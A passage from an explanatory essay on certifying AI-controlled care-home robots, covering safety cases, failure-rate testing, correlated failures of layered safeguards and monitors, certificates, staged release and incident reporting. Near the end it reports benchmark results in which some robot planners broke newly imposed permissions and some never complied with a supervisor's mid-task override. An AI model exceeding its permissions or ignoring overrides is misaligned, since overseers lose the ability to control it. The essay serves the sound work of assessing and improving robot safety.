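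The remaining option is to give the robot's judgement credit for reducing risk, but only as much as its measured failure rate supports. The assessor would write perhaps 300 scenes that the manufacturer hasn't seen, each with a danger that the robot could recognise only from the scene and not from the instruction. These would be mixed with matching scenes in which the same request is safe. The robot would have to act in each scene, either in a simulator or on hardware, with dummies in place of people and cold water in place of hot. If it carried out the dangerous request in 12 of the 300, the observed failure rate would be 4%, and the assessor could be 95% confident that the true rate for such scenes was below about 6.4%. The manufacturer could then claim that the robot's judgement removes at least 93% of that kind of risk. The claim would apply only to the tested version of the model, and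 the certificate should state how many safe tasks the robot needlessly restricted.

Models were a long way from that result at the end of 2026. If a robot in a care home is given one task a week whose danger only the image shows, it would attempt 52 dangerous tasks a year if it always obeyed. With Claude Fable 5.2's refusal rate for such dangers, it would attempt about 22. That reduction is worthwhile, and a manufacturer should use the best model it can get, but no assessor should let a resident's life depend on the model's refusals.

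For the soup, the assessor should therefore require an ordinary program that matches the resident to a diet record and blocks the delivery if there is no match. The model can still detect that the resident is falling asleep and call a care worker, but the assessor should not count this towards certification until someone has measured how often the model does it.

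## Making the safety case, granting the certificate and keeping it valid

By this stage, the assessor has force readings, stopping distances, proofs about the filter, test runs of the policy and a failure rate for the model's judgement. None of these alone shows that the care-home robot is safe enough to serve lunch, so the manufacturer has to connect them in a *safety case*. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

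*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, *evidence* is what establishes facts, such as test results, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the robot won't scald anyone while carrying soup. The evidence is 3,000 trips with a locked lid and no leaks. The argument is that soup can't scald anyone if it stays in the pot.

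This depends on assumptions, such as staff using the supplied pots, and the manufacturer should list them so that somebody can check them after the sale. The case should also include *counter-evidence*, which is anything the manufacturer found that weakens its claims. If the sensor once reported a locked lid when the lid was only resting on the rim, the assessor needs to know about the error and what the engineers changed. True evidence can also fail to support a claim. If all 3,000 trips used cold water, they don't show that the lid stays shut when steam builds up under it.

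Safety cases are well established in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers there work from precise specifications, and that an accepted case largely holds until the next design change. Developers of large AI models, however, discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Care staff might find out in March that the robot can open the oven, when the safety case has no claim about burns from oven racks.

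### What UL 4600 and AMLAS require

Makers of driverless cars had to argue that a learning system was safe before makers of kitchen robots did. Their main standard for this, UL 4600, dates from April 2020. It covers the quality of the safety argument. Phil Koopman, who helped to develop it, says "We're not standardizing the product" in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires items such as a hazard log but does not require a particular design process.

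UL 4600 also contains long lists of points for a design team to consider. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), states that these lists are not exhaustive and that the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case. According to Underwriters Laboratories, the standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk, so a manufacturer could follow all of it and still have to agree with the assessor on how many scalds a year are acceptable.

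UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the scope of UL 4600 as autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The standard is a poor fit for a robot that asks a care worker to confirm each delivery of hot liquid, because it doesn't cover how reliably people supervise. The standard also assumes that the product travels from one well-defined state to another, with human input such as a passenger's choice of destination. Unlike a new destination for a car, a new request to a kitchen robot can change the job it has to do.

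UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* recommends that robot makers adopt the car industry's hazard analysis, scenario-based testing and safety cases. The company sells help with all three, but the advice is sensible. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains why the car industry's older standards, which cover hardware faults, software faults and functional shortcomings, are insufficient for highly automated driving.

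AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that engineers can test on the model.
3. Collect suitable data and justify the choice.
4. Train the model.
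5. Verify it by testing, formal proof or both, using test data that played no part in training.
6. Install it in the whole system and test it there.

In the guidance's driving example, the requirement to identify pedestrians near a crossing becomes a rule that the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% too large in any dimension. For the soup, "don't spill on anyone" might become "keep the pot within 10 degrees of level". Each stage ends with a written argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of evidence in total.

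AMLAS doesn't set the acceptable level of risk either, but takes it from the wider safety process. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before release, especially classifiers. Imitation training is similar enough for much of the method to apply to a vision-language-action model. But the test data must cover a wide enough range of the situations the robot will meet, and nobody can show this for requests that staff haven't thought of yet.

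Extensions to other kinds of learning are at an early stage. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, with a delivery vehicle as its example, but leaves testing on a physical robot to future work. The closest work to the care-home robot may be *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which provides reusable arguments for vision-language-action models that drive cars.

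### A safety case or a list of limits?

An assessor could instead use a checklist of fixed limits, such as 140 newtons for clamping a chest. Two laboratories testing the same robot should get similar readings, buyers can compare robots, and a manufacturer can't argue that 150 newtons is acceptable. But a list of force limits doesn't cover hazards such as peanuts or a lamp cord caught around a pitcher, and a committee may take years to add a new limit.

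A safety case can cover any hazard that somebody has thought of, and it lets a manufacturer use a new protection, such as a locking lid, without waiting for a standard that mentions it. Koopman values this flexibility because the technology is changing quickly. But safety cases are harder to compare, because two manufacturers may make different claims about similar robots and support them with different tests.

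Safety cases are also easier to skew in the manufacturer's favor. The manufacturer chooses the claims, writes the argument, selects the evidence and usually pays the assessor, and people who start from a conclusion can generally find support for it. The assessor can make this harder by fixing the acceptable level of risk before seeing any results, choosing some of the tests, and having a colleague argue that the robot is unsafe.

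I would use fixed limits wherever they exist and a safety case for everything else. The manufacturer could then argue that a locked lid makes soup safe for the robot to carry, but not that a good policy makes a force of 150 newtons acceptable when the fixed limit is lower.

### A short case for the soup

The manufacturer might claim that the robot can carry hot soup to a resident's table for a care worker to serve, at a level of risk the care home and the assessor agreed on beforehand. The table covers the hazards identified earlier and adds a row for those nobody identified. The trial numbers are invented.

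| Hazard | Protection | Evidence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scald | Locked lid; the robot can't lift an unlocked pot | Drop and steam tests of the lid; 3,000 trips without a leak | A worn seal; a spill while the care worker serves |
| Collision | Scanner, brakes, speed limit, soft rims | Stopping distances with a full pot; force and pressure readings | A permitted bump that makes a frail resident fall |
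| Wet floor | Locked lid; an alarm if the pot gets lighter | Trips with deliberate leaks | Drips too small for the scale to detect |
| Wrong resident or unsafe food | A program that checks identity and diet record; a care worker who serves | 3,000 identity checks, including residents who swapped seats | A record that is out of date |
| Interruption | A fixed rule to put the pot down before any new task | 300 interrupted trips | No clear surface nearby |
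| Hazards nobody listed | The model's judgement, which gets no credit | The rate of new hazard types in a supervised trial | Unknown |

The trips alone don't support the scald claim very strongly. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 trips without a leak show only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 leak. A robot that carries soup ten times a day could still have three or four leaks a year. The drop and steam tests have to provide most of the support, because they show how much the lid can withstand.

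None of the listed protections depends on the policy acting safely, so the safety case can cover some instructions the robot was never tested on. If somebody asks for gravy at a table where the robot has never served, the evidence about the lid, the brakes and the diet check still applies. That evidence doesn't apply to a request to fry an egg, so the robot has to block that request.

### When layers miss the same dangers

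Manufacturers will also want to claim that several imperfect protections add up to a good one. Suppose the policy proposes a harmful act once in 1,000 requests, the model's judgement misses 5% of these, and the runtime filter misses 10%. If the misses are independent, the chance of harm per request is

1/1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5 in a million

If the filter misses everything that the model's judgement misses, the filter adds nothing:

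1/1,000 × 0.05 = 50 in a million

At 100 requests a day, the first figure means harm about once every five and a half years, and the second almost twice a year. The second is the worst case, because the two layers together can't miss more dangers than the better layer misses alone.

A shared sensor can bring the result close to that worst case. Suppose both layers use the same camera, and steam blinds it in 4% of dangerous situations, causing both to miss the danger. In the other 96%, the layers fail independently, and their overall miss rates are still 5% and 10%. The two layers then miss the same danger about 4.1% of the time, and harm follows about 41 times in a million.

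*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated a panel of three AI reviewers that fails when at least two are wrong. The panel failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks in normal conditions and on 99.6% when a fault affected the observations the reviewers shared. Adding reviewers wouldn't help much if they all received the same faulty observations.

Shared models cause a similar problem. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one software agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the missions where either failed. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap in failures, but choosing that model from a different company brought no clear further benefit.

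Different models still make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture, so the overlap may grow as models improve. Reading a model's internal activity instead of its answers doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the two methods on 15 models that judged whether claims were true. Pairs of models wrongly agreed on 9.1% of false claims with internal readings and 13.3% with written answers. But the improvement came from better accuracy, and the errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

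The manufacturer therefore has to justify any claim of independence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for an analysis of whether a sensor and the component that acts on its data are separate enough not to fail from the same cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) suggests using different kinds of sensors and training their networks on separate data. For the soup, the filter could rely on a thermal sensor and a laser scanner while the model uses the camera.

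Layers designed separately can still fail on the same requests, so the claim also needs a test of both layers together. If the layers failed independently, 0.5% of dangerous requests would get past both. To show with 95% confidence that the true share is below that, the manufacturer needs to test about 600 dangerous requests and find that none gets past both layers. Without this test, the assessor should assume 50 in a million.

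### What belongs on the certificate

A care-home manager will probably read the certificate but not the safety case, so the certificate has to state plainly what the assessor did and did not accept. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Robot | Model K2 with two arms, a standard gripper and the supplied trays and pots |
| Software | Policy 4.1, planner 2.3, filter 1.8, safety controller 1.2; automatic updates off |
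| Limits of use | Carrying tableware and locked containers up to 5 kg, in the kitchen and dining room |
| Users | Trained care staff; the robot takes no requests from residents or visitors |
| People nearby | Adults, including frail residents; no unaccompanied children |
| Excluded hazards | Wrong diet records; dangers that only the model's judgement could detect; deliberate misuse |
| Test results | Number of trials, failures and safe tasks needlessly refused |
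| Expiry | After 12 months, or on any change to the robot, software or limits above |

Manufacturers will be most reluctant to publish the list of excluded hazards. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) is a good model for disclosing such exclusions. It describes a chain of certified components that supervises a humanoid in a partly enclosed workspace, and evaluates that chain by established machinery methods. The chain can send a stop command, but the robot's balancing controller determines how the legs respond. The paper describes that response as a gap and doesn't try to certify it.

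### Releasing the robot in stages

Agility Robotics plans to move its humanoids from fenced areas to shared industrial spaces, then to places where trained employees work, such as the back rooms of hospitals, and eventually to shops and homes. The company expects to need much more evidence before its robots deal with the public. An assessor could set similar stages for the care home.

| Stage | Who may be near the robot | Evidence needed before the next stage |
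|---|---|---|
| Behind barriers | Nobody while it moves | Trials with dummies and cold water; a log of what staff would ask for |
| Shared kitchen | Trained staff, at a distance | Measured stops around real staff; few false alarms; no bypassed safety functions |
| Dining room, supervised | Residents, with a care worker beside the robot | Rates of near misses, needless questions and wrong approvals by staff |
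| Dining room, routine | Residents and visitors | Continued monitoring; separate tests with children and manipulative requests before allowing either |

Hawkins and colleagues describe a *shadow deployment*, in which engineers evaluate a new system in its real setting while an established one does the work. In the care home, staff could make their usual requests, and the robot could record what it would do while a care worker did the job. This would give the manufacturer a sample of real requests, which it couldn't get before release, without the risk of scalding somebody.

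A clean record at one stage is weak evidence that the robot will be safe at the next, because both the people around it and their requests change. A robot behind a barrier never encounters a resident who grabs its arm. Agility points out that each new stage opens a much larger market, which gives a company a reason to move on early. The assessor should therefore write down the conditions for entering each stage before the trial starts.

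### What ends the certificate's validity

An updated policy needs new evidence, and AMLAS requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. The manufacturer might not control when updates happen. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may change without notice. If the robot's planner runs on such a model, the manufacturer needs a contract that keeps the certified version available, or the certificate could lapse when the model changes.

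*Regression testing* means rerunning old tests on a new version to check whether anything has got worse. Rerunning a fraction of the tests catches obvious faults with little effort, but it can't preserve a strong claim about the failure rate. If the new policy is tested on 3,000 of the 30,000 requests used for the old one and passes them all, the result supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, whereas passing the full set would support one below 1 in 10,000. The manufacturer can avoid much of the retesting by basing its claims on parts that the update doesn't change. The evidence about the lid, the brakes and the force limits remains valid if the new policy can't bypass them.

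A new tool or skill can invalidate more of the safety case than a new policy, because it can add hazards. A bread knife, for example, can apply pressures that the assessor never measured. If the robot learns in use, it is harder to tell when its behaviour changed, because there is no update to mark the date. The certificate should therefore state what the robot may remember about residents and which rules those memories can never override.

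*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) tested how robot planners cope with an upgrade in the middle of a task. It reports results from 25 runs per planner in a simulated home. Each upgrade changed a skill's version or permissions, or marked the skill as obsolete.

| Planner | Upgrades detected | New permissions broken | Adaptation score (0 to 1) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
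| Chooses actions by how feasible they are | 68% | 28% | 0 | 100% |
| Pursues task success only | 40% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Writes code to combine skills | 40% | 47% | 0 | 100% |
| Checks versions and permissions | 100% | 0% | 0.32 | 80% |

The first three planners completed every task, so a test of task success would have missed their permission violations. The planner with the checks obeyed the new permissions but usually couldn't adapt its plan well. In a separate test, a supervisor tried to override the planners during a task. The planner with the checks always complied, the code-writing planner complied 40% of the time, and the other two never did.

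These results are more useful as a model for an assessor's own tests than as evidence about real robots. The researchers used simplified versions of the planners and gave one of them a version checker, so it is no surprise that it detected upgrades. If 25 runs produced no violations, that would show only that the violation rate is below about 11%.

*Drift* can make a certificate outdated even if nobody modifies the robot, for example when staff start to ask for harder jobs, new residents arrive or the gripper wears. Hawkins and colleagues require manufacturers to monitor the assumptions behind the safety case during use, plan what happens if one fails, and log the model's erroneous behaviour.

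One care home produces too little data to reveal drift quickly. Suppose the trial found one near miss per 1,000 requests. At 100 requests a day, the care home should expect about three near misses a month, and would see eight or more by chance in only about 1% of months. But if the true rate doubled, the count would reach eight in only about a quarter of months. Across 100 care homes like this, the expected total is 300 a month, and even a 20% increase would be easy to distinguish from chance. The certificate should therefore require the manufacturer to pool reports from all its robots.

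### When a change is a "substantial modification"

EU law has a narrower test for changes than the certificate needs. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a *substantial modification* as a physical or digital change after the sale that meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

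Whoever makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's legal duties. If the care home fits longer arms that could tip the robot over, it has probably made such a change. A monthly policy update that the manufacturer planned from the start doesn't count, even if it makes the robot more dangerous. But the Regulation treats planned digital changes as part of a machine's lifetime, so an assessor can reasonably ask how the manufacturer will test them.

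A downloaded skill is harder to classify. Suppose the care home installs another company's program for handing out medicine. The manufacturer didn't plan for this program, which creates a serious new hazard. But the remedy might be a check against each resident's prescription, which is neither a guard nor a measure for stability, and lawyers could argue over whether it counts as a protective device. The definition fits crushing and tipping much better than hazards that depend on context, so the certificate should lapse after any new skill, whatever the law calls the change. A novel instruction isn't a modification, because it changes neither the hardware nor the software.

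### Incidents in the field

Nobody seems to have published an injury rate for robots that run on learned policies. The best-known recent accident involved a robot following a programmed routine. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a Unitree G1 humanoid performing martial arts at a Chinese amusement park had kicked a kindergarten boy who leaned in close. He reportedly had no serious injury. Engineers said the robot was working "as intended", according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026).

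If that is right, the missing protection was a barrier or sensor that would have stopped the kick. Lim puts the robot's kicking force at about 100 newtons but doesn't explain how it was measured. DGUV's limit for a brief bump to an adult's abdomen is 220 newtons, so a robot could kick with 100 newtons of force and still meet the adult limit. The experts Lim cites said such a kick could injure a small child's internal organs, which is a good reason for a certificate to exclude use around unaccompanied children until someone has tested the robot's safety around them.

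Lim also mentions a G1 that injured a child with its arm during a dance in March, and a robot that left its track at a competition and hit a spectator. Three news stories aren't enough to calculate an injury rate. Trock (2026), in *China Has So Many Humanoid Robots*, reports that China has tens of thousands of humanoids in operation, but calculating a rate also requires the hours they spend near people and a count of the injuries that nobody filmed.

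Public registers can help with the count. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* documents a 2019 accident in which a worker entered a machine to fix a laser and closed the interlocked door behind them. The register accepts a case based on one document from a regulator or court, but requires two independent sources if it relies on news reports. For AI-driven robots, a useful report would also include the exact request, the software versions and what each protection did, because investigators need these details to tell a bad plan from a failed filter.

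Incident reports can also change the law. When the European Commission decides which machines to put on the list for compulsory outside assessment, it has to consider accidents and serious near misses. Member states must send it data every five years, and the next deadline is in July 2030. If care homes don't report near misses, the Commission will have less reason to add robots like theirs to the list.

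When reports reveal a serious fault, the manufacturer has to deal with the robots it has already sold as well as those in warehouses. Under the Regulation, a *withdrawal* keeps products in the supply chain from reaching users, and a *recall* aims to get back products that users already have. China's new identification system for humanoids, which Trock describes, could make affected robots easier to trace. A manufacturer can also disable a faulty skill remotely, which is much faster than collecting the robots. But the command should take effect only after a robot has put down whatever it is carrying, or the robot could be left holding a pot of hot soup beside a resident.
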